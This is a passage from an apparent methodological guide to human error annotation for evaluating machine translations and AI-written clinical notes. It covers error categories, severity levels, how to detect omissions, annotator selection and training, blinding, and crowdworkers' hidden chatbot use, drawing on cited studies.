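Every additional category gives annotators another decision to make. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE) criticizes MQM for having overlapping entries, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", and for putting "Unjustified euphemism" under mistranslation, where annotators may not look for it. A long list may still lack the category an annotator needs. MQM has no entry for tautology, a common fault in Russian and French. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, proposed a separate list for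 Asian languages because they thought error lists designed for European languages fit them poorly. A shorter list seems easier to use, but the RATE study can't show how much the shortening helped because it didn't have the same annotators try both lists.

Annotators confuse categories even when there are only six. Thomson and colleagues asked four people to recheck 796 basketball errors on which the original annotators had not fully agreed. All four confirmed the recorded category for 84% of them. Many disagreements were about whether an error was a wrong number or a wrong word, as with "double-double", a word that means reaching ten or more in two statistics.

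A reasonable compromise is to give annotators five to ten categories and ask them to write a correction for each error. Analysts can then use the corrections to divide the errors more finely without anyone rereading the texts. For example, they could find that most wrong numbers are halftime scores even if the annotators had no category for halftime scores.

### Two severity levels or five

An error's category doesn't determine how serious it is. Freitag and colleagues had annotators choose the severity separately, and gave the example of leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma". This is a punctuation error, but it is major because it changes the meaning.

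They defined major errors as real mistakes in translation or grammar, and minor ones as smaller imperfections. They left out "critical", the highest severity level in many versions of MQM, because its meaning often depends on context. A mistranslated quantity might be critical in a medicine leaflet but trivial in a novel, and their annotators were marking general news. When the text's use is known, a critical level is easier to define. According to Reiter, the doctors who checked consultation notes for Moramarco and colleagues only had to decide whether each error was critical.

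RATE uses five severity levels, from faults that native speakers might overlook to those that severely damage meaning or readability. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* argues that many errors fall between minor and major. Its annotators used the middle level for about 27% of the errors they marked, which is consistent with this, but annotators may also choose a middle level when they can't decide.

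The same study provides some evidence that two levels are enough for ranking systems. When the researchers converted the five levels to major and minor, ignoring the mildest errors, the scores still separated all eight translation systems. The professional translators spent much longer on each segment than WMT's annotators, which may have mattered more than the number of levels. Five levels may still help someone choose which errors to repair first.

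For most studies, two clearly defined levels, major and minor, seem a sensible start, with a critical level added if some errors could cause serious harm. It helps to define each level by its effect on the reader. In a consultation note, a critical error could be one that might change treatment, a major error one that gives a wrong picture of the case, and a minor error one that does neither. The evaluator can decide later how many points to deduct for each level.

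### Rules for hard cases

One mistake can make several statements wrong. Thomson and Reiter describe a sentence that gave Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds. Those were Solomon Hill's figures, and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Their rule was to choose the annotation with the fewest errors, which here means marking the name.

This rule is harder to apply when a sentence is badly muddled. Thomson and colleagues give an example about a player whom the system called Dwyane Dragic. One annotator assumed the name meant Goran Dragić and marked seven errors, while another assumed it meant Lou Williams and marked nine. Finding the smallest set of errors means working out every plausible version of the sentence, which takes time.

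Counting only the original mistake can also hide its harmful consequences. In the scientific question-answering study, the system expanded BVI as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", then based its explanation on the wrong kind of sound source. A reader might notice the first error and still believe the explanation. Annotators can mark the original mistake and link any separate false claims to it, so analysts can count them together or apart. A pronoun that only refers back to a wrong name shouldn't count again. But under Thomson and Reiter's rules, two wrong numbers in a score such as 30–20 count as two errors, because each needs its own correction.

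Sometimes the same words contain several unrelated errors. The MQM instructions, reproduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), tell annotators to record only the most severe one. The basketball scheme instead used a fixed order: names, numbers, context, words, uncheckable claims, then other errors. Some annotators who wanted to report two errors got around this by marking a player's first name as one kind of error and the surname as the other. Allowing two categories on one span is a better solution if the software supports it.

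A sentence may also be too garbled for anyone to separate its errors. After a pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a category called "non-translation", which covers the whole segment and replaces all other marks. They also limited annotators to the five worst errors in any segment, so that long segments wouldn't dominate the scores. This cap is unsuitable when someone needs a full list of errors to repair the text. RATE's annotators found an average of 4.66 errors per segment, so many segments probably had more than five.

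Claims that annotators can't check need their own category. Thomson and Reiter used one for claims that nobody could verify, such as what a player was worried about, and for claims that would take too long to check. Annotators looked back no more than five games. They could still disagree about claims that covered more games, because some annotators could work out the answer from the last five. For example, a team that has lost its last five games can't have won four of its last eight. The instructions should allow such reasoning and set a time limit for checking, and analysts should report uncheckable claims separately from false ones.

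Source texts contain errors too. The MQM instructions have annotators mark these separately in the source and still mark any resulting errors in the translation. *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a study of translation into Indian languages, had annotators highlight the source error and left the sentence out of the scoring. Excluding the sentence avoids penalizing a system for bad input, but it hides how well the system handles typing mistakes, which users often make. Keeping such sentences and labeling them is usually better, because analysts can then calculate the results with and without them.

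True but misleading statements are among the hardest to judge. The three researchers who annotated texts for Song and colleagues used a "misleading" category and agreed on it hardly better than chance. Thomson and Reiter define context errors more narrowly, as phrases that lead the reader to a false conclusion, but all three annotators agreed on only 7 of 19, compared with 124 of 184 number errors. Such errors still matter, so annotators should use the category only if they write down the false conclusion. If a text says that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, for example, the annotator might write that readers would wrongly think he played for the Grizzlies.

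The scheme also needs a place for matters of taste, or annotators will record them as errors. Freitag and colleagues provided a "neutral" level for purely subjective opinions, and marks at that level didn't affect the score. Experts can have opposite tastes. In the question-answering study, some scientists wanted full technical detail, and others called the same amount wordy. An annotator who marks a stylistic error should be able to say how it hinders the reader or which rule in the client's style guide it breaks. Otherwise the mark should be neutral.

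## Finding what a text leaves out

The invented Note A omits the patient's penicillin allergy, so an annotator has no words to highlight. To notice the omission, the annotator has to read the whole consultation and remember it while reading the note. Telling annotators to "mark all errors, including omissions" doesn't ensure that they do this.

Most of what a summary leaves out should be left out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the discharge summaries that clinicians wrote. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes. Only 5.9% stated something that the summary also stated, another 30.5% supported the summary indirectly, and 63.5% had no counterpart in it. The model agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample, so these percentages are rough. Still, an annotator who marked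 every absent sentence would produce a very long list with few real faults.

Real omissions are still common. In a review that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries. They may have missed other omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the other errors. Omissions may be harder to catch than wrong statements when the source is a long hospital record, but the experiment didn't test this.

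### Marking the gap in the source

Translation has the simplest solution, because a translation should normally carry over everything in the source. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English test items for language models that the DeepL service had translated into other languages. Professional translators and linguists annotated 225 translated items in nine languages, using a shortened version of MQM. For each item, the annotator followed these steps:

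1. Decide whether the translation is free of errors.
2. Highlight any wrong words in the translation and choose a category and severity.
3. Highlight the corresponding words in the English source. For an omission, highlight only the source, and for an addition, only the translation.
4. Write a corrected translation with as few changes as possible.
5. Answer whether the marks cover all the important errors.
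6. Add a comment if something needs explaining.

The highlight in the source shows what is missing, and the corrected translation shows where it should go. This takes little extra work, since a translator has to read the source anyway and these items were short. But the software must let annotators mark both texts, and analysts need to treat source marks separately. Thellmann and colleagues mainly measured agreement by comparing positions in the translation, where an omission has no position. They also had only one annotator per language, so the study can't show whether two professionals would mark the same omissions.

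Highlighting the source works less well for summaries, because annotators would have to decide about every sentence in a long record. To shorten the search, Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a summary. The model picks the 100 most likely sentences, and a language model then checks which of them a new summary fails to cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. The software took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary, not counting the clinicians' time. But a model that learns from clinicians' past choices will probably give a low rank to anything they habitually forget. A list of ten candidates also can't show the total number of omissions.

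### Listing the required facts first

Another approach is to decide what the text must contain before anyone sees what a system wrote. In a version Laura Dietz describes in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, experts list the pieces of information that matter for each request, and a language model looks for them in the outputs. Researchers have used such lists, whose entries they call nuggets, for over two decades. Dietz warns that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own tend to adopt it. A fluent summary could have a similar effect, since readers may assume that whatever it covers is what matters.

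With human annotators, the procedure could run as follows:

1. An expert reads the source, without any outputs, and lists the facts that the intended reader needs, one per line.
2. A second expert checks the list against the source, and together they grade the importance of each fact.
3. Annotators look for each fact in each output and record it as present, partly present, wrong or absent.
4. If an output reveals a necessary fact that the experts overlooked, they add it and the annotators recheck all the other outputs for it.

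The last step is there because people can't always state their criteria in advance. Dietz cites Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade and that some criteria depend on which outputs they see.

A short list for the invented consultation about chest tightness might give these results:

| Required fact | Importance | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | Major | Present | Present |
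| Three-week history | Minor | Present | Wrong: "about a month" |
| Comes on when walking | Major | Present | Present |
| Allergy to penicillin | Major | Absent | Present |

The invented statement "Sleeps well" in Note B doesn't appear in the table, because nobody would list it as a required fact. Annotators therefore still have to check the statements in the output against the source.

Annotators also have to search the whole output before recording a fact as absent. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in consultation notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. When they tried to delete facts completely to create test notes, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

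The best evidence for checking a text against a list of facts comes from tests on LLM judges. Fox and colleagues found that judges that read the whole note and gave one verdict couldn't reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones. A program that first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions, along with 2.7% of the complete notes. Human experts may benefit more or less from a list, but they face the same difficulty when asked an open question such as "Is anything missing?"

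Most of the effort goes into writing the lists. In the same study, human-written lists averaged about 24 facts per consultation. Experts write each list once and can use it for every system, so comparing five systems would take about 120 quick checks per consultation. For a single system, writing the list may take longer than checking the text against it.

For consultation notes, it takes less work to ask the doctor who saw the patient what is missing. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 AI-drafted notes for accidental omissions and other errors, and rated the harm each error could cause. They didn't need to study a transcript, but they could only report what they remembered.

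### Counting facts

Evaluators can measure how much each system leaves out by counting facts. In *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) asked three general practitioners to assess very short summaries of medical reports. The reports in the full collection averaged 589 words, and each came with a human-written description averaging 21 words. For each of ten reports, the doctors read the report and counted the facts in its description, which served as the reference. They then read summaries from four systems and counted the facts in each, how many of those facts were also in the reference, and how many were correct according to the report.

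Recall is the share of the reference's facts that also appear in the output, so it falls when the output leaves any of them out. The doctors didn't count all the facts in the full report, since even an excellent 21-word summary would contain only a small fraction of them. Precision is the share of the output's facts that also appear in the reference, and accuracy is the share that the source confirms. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) adds an omission rate, which is the number of omitted facts divided by the number in the reference.

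An invented example shows how these measures differ:

> **Reference (invented).** 58-year-old man. Chest tightness for three weeks, on walking. Allergic to penicillin. ECG ordered. Started aspirin 75 mg. Review in one week.
>
> **Output (invented).** 58-year-old man with chest tightness on walking. Does not smoke. ECG ordered. Started aspirin 300 mg.

If "58-year-old man" counts as one fact, the reference has eight facts and the output has six. They share four: the patient, the tightness, the walking and the ECG. The output gives the wrong dose of aspirin and leaves out three others. It also adds that the patient doesn't smoke, which the source confirms.

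| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 shared ÷ 6 in output | 0.67 |
| Recall | 4 shared ÷ 8 in reference | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 5 correct ÷ 6 in output | 0.83 |
| Omission rate | 3 omitted ÷ 8 in reference | 0.38 |

Recall is 0.5, but the omission rate is only 0.38, because the wrong dose lowers recall without being an omission. The statement about smoking lowers precision, although it is true and may be useful. None of the measures accounts for how important each fact is, so adding "for three weeks" would raise recall to 5 ÷ 8, the same as adding the penicillin allergy.

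People also disagree about what counts as one fact. The three doctors found two, five and three facts in the same sentence about an 83-year-old woman with diabetes who wanted foot care. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25 to 0.55 for the raw counts, but 0.87 to 0.90 for precision, recall and accuracy. The doctors agreed more on the ratios because a doctor who divides facts finely does so in both texts. If somebody split every fact in the example in two, recall would be 8 ÷ 16, still 0.50. The systems in this study mostly copied phrases from the reports, which probably made the facts easier to match. Agreement could be lower for LLM summaries that reword and combine facts.

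The method requires a lot of counting. Each doctor makes 130 counts, one for each of ten references and three for each of 40 summaries. Highlighting the facts was optional, and without highlights the counts don't show which facts were missing.

Its results also depend on the reference, which may have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. A system that copied such a note would get perfect recall. Dividing by the number of facts on a list of required facts therefore seems better than dividing by the number in a human-written summary. Annotators then all count the same units, and the results show which facts are missing.

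### Omissions in records of poisoned patients

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, studied 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each used earlier notes about the patient to write the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three senior emergency physicians compared these records and the original ones with the earlier notes, without knowing the source of each record. They counted an omission when clinically relevant information in the notes was missing from the record.

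| Average per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Quality score (5 to 25) | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |

Omissions were the most common error in all three groups and accounted for most of the difference between the models and the physicians. The quality score did not reflect them, since DeepSeek had the most omissions and the highest score. The UCSF discharge summaries showed a similar pattern.

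The definition left each evaluator to decide what was clinically relevant, and Zhu and colleagues report agreement for the quality scores but not for the error counts. Another team might therefore have counted many more omissions or far fewer. The difference between the models and the physicians is more trustworthy than the counts, because the same blinded evaluators judged all the records. That difference also seems to matter clinically, since the models' typical omissions included changes in vital signs and abnormal findings from abdominal examinations, while the physicians typically left out minor findings from scans.

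### What physicians leave out of the same notes

A count of omissions in machine-written text means little unless we know what people leave out. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 discharge notes drafted by an LLM at a hospital in Seoul and found six omissions. Six physicians had already written notes by hand for the same 50 cases. The team checked for each missing item in the six handwritten notes for that case, and in 21 of those 36 notes the physician had left it out too.

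Song and colleagues concluded that the missing items were probably of little importance and not critical to safety. That may be right, but the physicians took a median of about 70 seconds to write a note, so they may have forgotten things that mattered. In the other 15 notes, a physician did think the item worth including. How often people leave something out doesn't show whether a later reader needs it. The evidence would have been stronger if someone had graded the importance of the six items before looking at the handwritten notes.

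The comparison was also one-sided, because the team checked the physicians' notes only for information that the LLM had left out. Those notes may have had many other omissions, since blinded evaluators rated them less complete than the LLM drafts, at 4.03 compared with 4.34 out of 5. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found a significant omission in a summary that another clinician had written. To find out whether a system leaves out more than people do, annotators should examine both kinds of text in full, without knowing who wrote them.

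### Deciding what matters before counting

The number of omissions can vary greatly with how important a missing fact must be to count. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had drafted from recorded consultations. One language model listed possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute them. The panel upheld only 78 of 1,284 possible omissions. A further check of 40 that it rejected found that it had judged 17 unimportant and 9 unnecessary in that kind of note, and had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

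The team then gave one of the reviewing models a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. On a sample of the notes, it upheld 79.0% of possible errors of all kinds, up from 9.3% under the strict instruction. By Fox and colleagues' figures, the omissions it upheld in the same notes rose from about 27 to about 290. Human experts might vary less, but they don't necessarily share the strict standard. Two clinicians looked at 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and judged all 13 genuine.

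Written definitions of importance seem to help graders agree. Two language models that graded facts without written definitions agreed only slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two others that used them reached 0.66, though they also graded different facts, so the definitions may not explain the whole gain. The definitions set out three levels based on an error's likely consequences, like the severity levels suggested earlier for consultation notes. A clinician from outside the team used them to grade 12 errors and matched the existing grade for nine, differing by one level on the other three.

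An entry for omissions in consultation notes might combine such definitions with rules for the awkward cases:

> **Omission (invented entry).** The consultation contains a fact that the next doctor needs, and the note doesn't give it anywhere, in any wording. Allergies, current medicines, the working diagnosis, abnormal findings and follow-up plans are always necessary. Normal findings are necessary only if they rule out a diagnosis that the doctor was considering. If the note gives the fact wrongly, the error is an "Incorrect statement" instead.

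Evaluators can try the entry on a few good human-written notes before the main study. If annotators find several omissions in each note, an experienced doctor should decide whether the entry requires too much or the notes leave out information the next doctor needs.

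## Choosing and training the annotators

Evaluators first have to work out what kinds of knowledge annotators need to judge the texts. For example, annotators can only follow a rule to record missing "abnormal findings" if they can recognise an abnormal finding. Expertise alone isn't enough, because people can know a subject well and still read carelessly or misapply the scheme.

### Four kinds of competence

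The table uses the invented consultation about chest tightness to show what can go wrong when an annotator lacks one of them.

| Competence | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Treats the missing penicillin allergy as minor |
| Language skill | If the patient spoke Russian, accepts "pain" as a translation of the word for tightness |
| Knowledge of the case | Can't say whether anybody asked about sleep |
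| Practice in annotation | Marks the wrong duration and stops looking, or marks it twice under different categories |

Few people have all four, but some are easier to supply than others. A recording or transcript gives any doctor most of the facts of a case, and annotators can get practice in a few days. Nobody can teach medicine or Russian in a training session, so evaluators should recruit for subject and language and train for the rest. For a translated medicine leaflet, it may be easier to have a translator mark language errors and a pharmacist mark dose errors than to find one person who can do both.

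Using annotators who already know the case can also be a problem. The doctor who saw the patient is the best judge of what a note leaves out, but may have written one of the notes and would then recognise it.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of second passes over marked translations, used only professional translators who regularly do MQM, and notes that its findings may not apply to less experienced people. An evaluator who hires translators new to error marking shouldn't expect the same results straight away.

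### Three groups judge the same translations

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, first published in November 2025, gives the most detailed evidence on how much the choice of annotators matters. It compares three sets of judgments of English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, covering seven machine systems and a human translation.

WMT's own annotators had used ESA, and the researchers had in-house evaluators do nearly the same task. These evaluators were native Russian speakers who had passed an English test at C1, the second-highest level on the European scale, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. Thirteen professional translators then judged the same texts with RATE, which is more detailed and replaces ESA's single score with separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

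| | WMT annotators (ESA) | In-house evaluators (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per segment | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems told apart by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems told apart by errors | 4 | 5 | 8 |

A segment here is one system's translation of one passage. Systems belong to the same group if a statistical test finds no clear difference between them, so eight groups would mean every system had its own place in the ranking.

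The in-house evaluators found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators with almost the same protocol, so ESA itself can't explain why WMT's annotators found so few. The researchers conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the right protocol. But the in-house evaluators also saw all eight translations of a passage together, had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian, and spent over four times as long on each segment. WMT's annotators might have found many of the same errors with two more minutes per segment. People and working conditions together made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was due to skill.

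The step from in-house evaluators to translators is harder to interpret, because both the people and the protocol changed. Nearly all the additional errors that the translators marked were minor. Their error annotations separated the systems into eight groups instead of five, but their scores separated only one more group than the in-house scores did. The step from WMT to the in-house evaluators showed the opposite pattern, with a large gain from the scores and a small one from the errors. Which step looks more important therefore depends on which row of the table is cited.

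Nobody had a list of the true errors, so a group that marked more errors wasn't necessarily more accurate. The translators marked 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators marked, and the in-house evaluators marked 52% of those the translators marked. When several in-house evaluators marked the same texts, pairs of them overlapped by 59%, so the two groups differed about as much as two in-house evaluators did. The translators also appear to have marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, but that figure is inflated because it treats every segment in which WMT's annotators marked nothing as fully covered.

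Five of the six authors work at Yandex, whose translation system is among the eight. Ranked by errors, it came sixth according to WMT's annotators, third according to the in-house evaluators and fifth according to the translators. The third place means little, because the next two translations were less than 0.2 points behind, and the translators' ranking was not favorable to the company. Still, the results would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the study in another language.

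### The same protocol for evaluators and translators

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Yandex, removes one of these problems. The researchers gave translators and in-house evaluators the same training materials and had both groups use RATE on 600 English-to-Russian translations. Three translators marked each text. The researchers used two of those translators' marks as the reference and checked how well everyone else's matched.

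| | Third translator | In-house evaluator | WMT annotator (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the key's errors found | 47% | 39% | 12% |
| Share of the key's serious errors found | 65% | 56% | 27% |
| Share of own marks that match the key | 44% | 47% | 62% |
| Picked the better of two translations | 75% | 68% | 43% |
| Cost of marking 10,000 segments | $48,920 | $6,500 | Not given |

Under the same protocol, professional translators still do better than in-house evaluators, but not by much. They find more errors, especially serious ones, while the in-house evaluators' marks match the key slightly more often. The key probably favours the translators, because it consists of marks by colleagues who passed the same selection test, so some of the errors that only the in-house evaluators marked may be real.

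The translators' work cost about seven and a half times as much. That seems worth paying when a missed serious error could do harm, but harder to justify for ranking systems on ordinary news. The in-house evaluators were trained and read both languages well. A layperson checking a clinical note lacks much more of the needed expertise, so the narrow gap between the evaluators and the translators may not carry over to medicine.

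### Testing candidates

A degree or ten years in a job is easy to verify but doesn't show that someone reads closely. Applicants for the RATE study took a test in which they had to use context and check facts to correct a machine translation, and those who passed had an interview.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study in which crowdworkers labelled quotations from interviews, took its test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. This is fair to candidates, because nobody fails for holding a defensible minority view. It also makes the questions easy, so they can screen out people who haven't understood the task but not those who overlook subtle errors.

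A test for error annotation needs some hard items as well. For consultation notes, it might consist of a short transcript and a note that contains six known faults, including a missing allergy and a dose ten times too high, and two statements that look odd but are correct. The evaluator should count missed faults and false alarms separately, because a candidate who marks every sentence will find all six faults. A second expert should check the answer key, and candidates should briefly explain their marks. Otherwise the evaluator may reject people for noticing a fault that the test's author missed.

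### Worked examples and calibration

Marked examples are as useful for training annotators as they are in the error scheme. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), the evaluators received sample annotations along with the table of error definitions.

Popov and colleagues also held a calibration session before the main work, in which all annotators went over a small set of marked examples and discussed the borderline cases. Where the budget allows, a fuller version could run like this:

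1. Each annotator reads the scheme and studies several marked texts.
2. As in the pilot of the error scheme, everyone marks three or four new texts alone and the group then settles its differences.
3. The group repeats this with new texts until the remaining differences are matters of judgment that no rule would settle.
4. During the main study, annotators work alone. Now and then the evaluator slips in a text that the group has already settled, to see whether anyone's standards have shifted.

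Working alone in the last step matters because once annotators have discussed a text, their opinions of it are no longer independent, and their agreement is weak evidence of how clear the errors are. In the main study by Popov and colleagues, each translator marked texts independently. For a separate set of eight passages, each in 12 translations, the translators worked in overlapping groups and settled their differences by discussion.

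They used the second set as examples for language models that mark errors. Models given these examples found errors better than models given WMT's marks or a single translator's marks. This suggests that discussion produces cleaner marks, though the models' scores depended on agreement with translators from the same pool.

### Pay and time

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports that its translators earned twice the hourly wage of the in-house evaluators. The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. A fixed fee per text rewards speed, and the fastest way to annotate a text is to mark no errors. Hourly pay removes that incentive. If a platform only allows fixed fees, those running the evaluation can follow the crowdworker study above, which aimed to pay $12 an hour and raised the fee when the work took longer than expected.

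Evaluators often underestimate how long annotation takes. The RATE translators needed a median of 14.39 minutes for a segment of news and 3.84 minutes for one of social media, where segments were about a third as long. A pilot should therefore include each kind of text. It should also measure the average time, not just the median, because a few difficult texts can take up much of the budget. In the follow-up, translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment, but an average of about 21 based on their total hours. The in-house evaluators took a median of 5 minutes and an average of nearly 10.

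Error annotation is also tiring. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* recruited professional translators and linguists through the online platform Prolific, but few completed the task. The researchers attributed this to the time and concentration it demands. Popov and colleagues divided the work among many translators, so each marked only about 17 segments per round. Small batches reduce fatigue, but each additional annotator needs training and applies their own standard of strictness.

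### Hiding which system wrote the text

Annotators who know that a text comes from a machine, or from their own employer's machine, may look harder for errors or forgive them more easily. Researchers should remove system names, vary the order of the texts and strip out formatting that only one system produces. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* gave its annotators five English versions of Japanese company texts without saying where they came from. When ChatGPT had instructions about the translations' purpose, its versions received better error scores than the human ones. If the annotators had known which versions were ChatGPT's, a reader could attribute that result to enthusiasm for AI or a wish to be generous.

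Blinding often fails. One system may always write longer notes or often use a certain phrase, and an annotator who reads a hundred of its texts will notice. It helps to ask annotators at the end to guess the origin of a few texts. If they guess much better than chance, the evaluator can check whether they were harsher on the systems they recognised. Developers shouldn't annotate their own system's output, since they know what it tends to look like.

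### When crowdworkers use chatbots

Many evaluators use crowdworkers because experts are expensive. Reiter warns about chatbots, citing *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Software flagged people who had pasted text or typed far too little for the length of their answers, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with AI or other outside help, despite measures to deter it.

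The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An evaluator who keeps only the highest scorers on a test might therefore select the people who use chatbots.

The problem is far worse on some platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Based on participants' copying and pasting and their own admissions, the researchers suspected 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot. They couldn't verify this, but misjudgments are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

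All these participants were writing answers to open questions, not marking errors. Annotators who mark errors may be less likely to use a chatbot, because the task requires some work by hand, or more likely, because it is duller. Error annotation is also harder to monitor, since someone can give a chatbot a screenshot of the text, ask for the mistakes and highlight them with a mouse, leaving no suspicious keystrokes. If annotators must also type a correction or a reason for each mark, the software can record their keystrokes.

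The usual precautions help only partly:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants who received this request, compared with four of 50 without it. The difference could be chance, but the request costs nothing.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.
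- **Looking for fast workers.** In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of 100 researchers with experience of crowdsourcing had seen chatbot-written answers, and 28 of those 44 took unusual speed as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower than the rest.
- **Planting errors.** A worker who catches a planted error may have read the text or may have given it to a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, warns that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

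According to the same review, the risk is lower where researchers supervise participants or check their identity. For error annotation, evaluators can do both by using a small group of annotators they know by name and holding some of the work in live sessions. Some annotators may still use chatbots, since a busy doctor may be tempted too, and the studies above included no professional annotators. The contract should state whether annotators may use AI and for what, and should forbid pasting patient records into a public chatbot.

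Excluding chatbots doesn't make crowdworkers competent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts for tasks from published studies, with pasting disabled and checks for bots. Language models agreed with human coders more than the crowdworkers did. The labels were for whole texts, but marking errors is hardly easier. An evaluator who would be satisfied with a chatbot's marks can get them directly, for less money, and say which model made them.

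### Making scarce experts go further

Some experts charge too much to read everything. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. The simplest way to save money is to give such experts only the work that needs their expertise. Someone else can check the finished annotations for missing severities or marks on the wrong words. Thellmann and colleagues did this, and used the annotator's comments to resolve irregular cases. Such checks catch data-entry mistakes, but not errors in the text that the annotator overlooked or misjudged.

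A two-tier design saves more. Trained evaluators mark all the texts, and specialists settle the doubtful cases, such as marks that two evaluators disagree on, marks an evaluator calls uncertain, and possible critical errors. At Popov and colleagues' prices, having in-house evaluators mark 10,000 segments and translators recheck a fifth of them would cost about $16,300, a third of the price of using translators throughout. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because doubtful segments take longer than average.

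Specialists see only what the evaluators flag, so they cannot recover errors the evaluators miss. In the follow-up study, in-house evaluators missed 44% of the serious errors in the translators' key. Hiring more evaluators may not help much. When *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* used three in-house evaluators per segment instead of one, the results did not separate the systems into more groups, although the ranking moved slightly closer to the translators'.

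Specialists should also read a random sample of the segments in which the evaluators found no errors. If they find two serious errors in 100 such segments, that rate gives a rough estimate of how many remain in the segments they didn't read. If they find 20, the evaluators need more training or the specialists need to read every segment.

Evaluators can also choose which texts the experts see. Unell and colleagues propose Metric Match, a method for checking whether an LLM judge's scores match people's scores. Several language models first score every text. A program then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the models agree with the judge about as closely as they do across the whole collection. Experts score only that sample. The method needed 32.5% fewer expert scores than ordinary random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

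Unell and colleagues tested this only on scores, so it may not work for marked errors. A sample that is typical in how much models agree may still contain too few of the rare, serious errors that the experts are there to find. Until somebody tests it on marked errors, a random sample is safer for estimating how common errors are. Experts can also read suspicious texts, as long as the evaluator leaves those out of the estimate.

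## Showing texts one at a time, side by side or already marked

The same expert may mark different errors in a text depending on what else is on the screen. An annotator who sees one translation can only compare it with the source. When three translations are shown side by side, an error in one may draw attention to the same error in another. An annotator who starts from existing marks mainly corrects and adds to them. Nearly all the evidence on these arrangements comes from machine translation, so people who evaluate other kinds of text should pilot them first.

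### What is on the screen

In a typical translation study, annotators see the whole source document next to its translation, because some errors only appear across segments, such as a technical term translated two different ways. For a consultation note, they would see the whole note next to the transcript or recording. They should also see any instructions the system received. WMT (2026) announced that its test items would come with extra instructions and that failing to follow them would count as an error.

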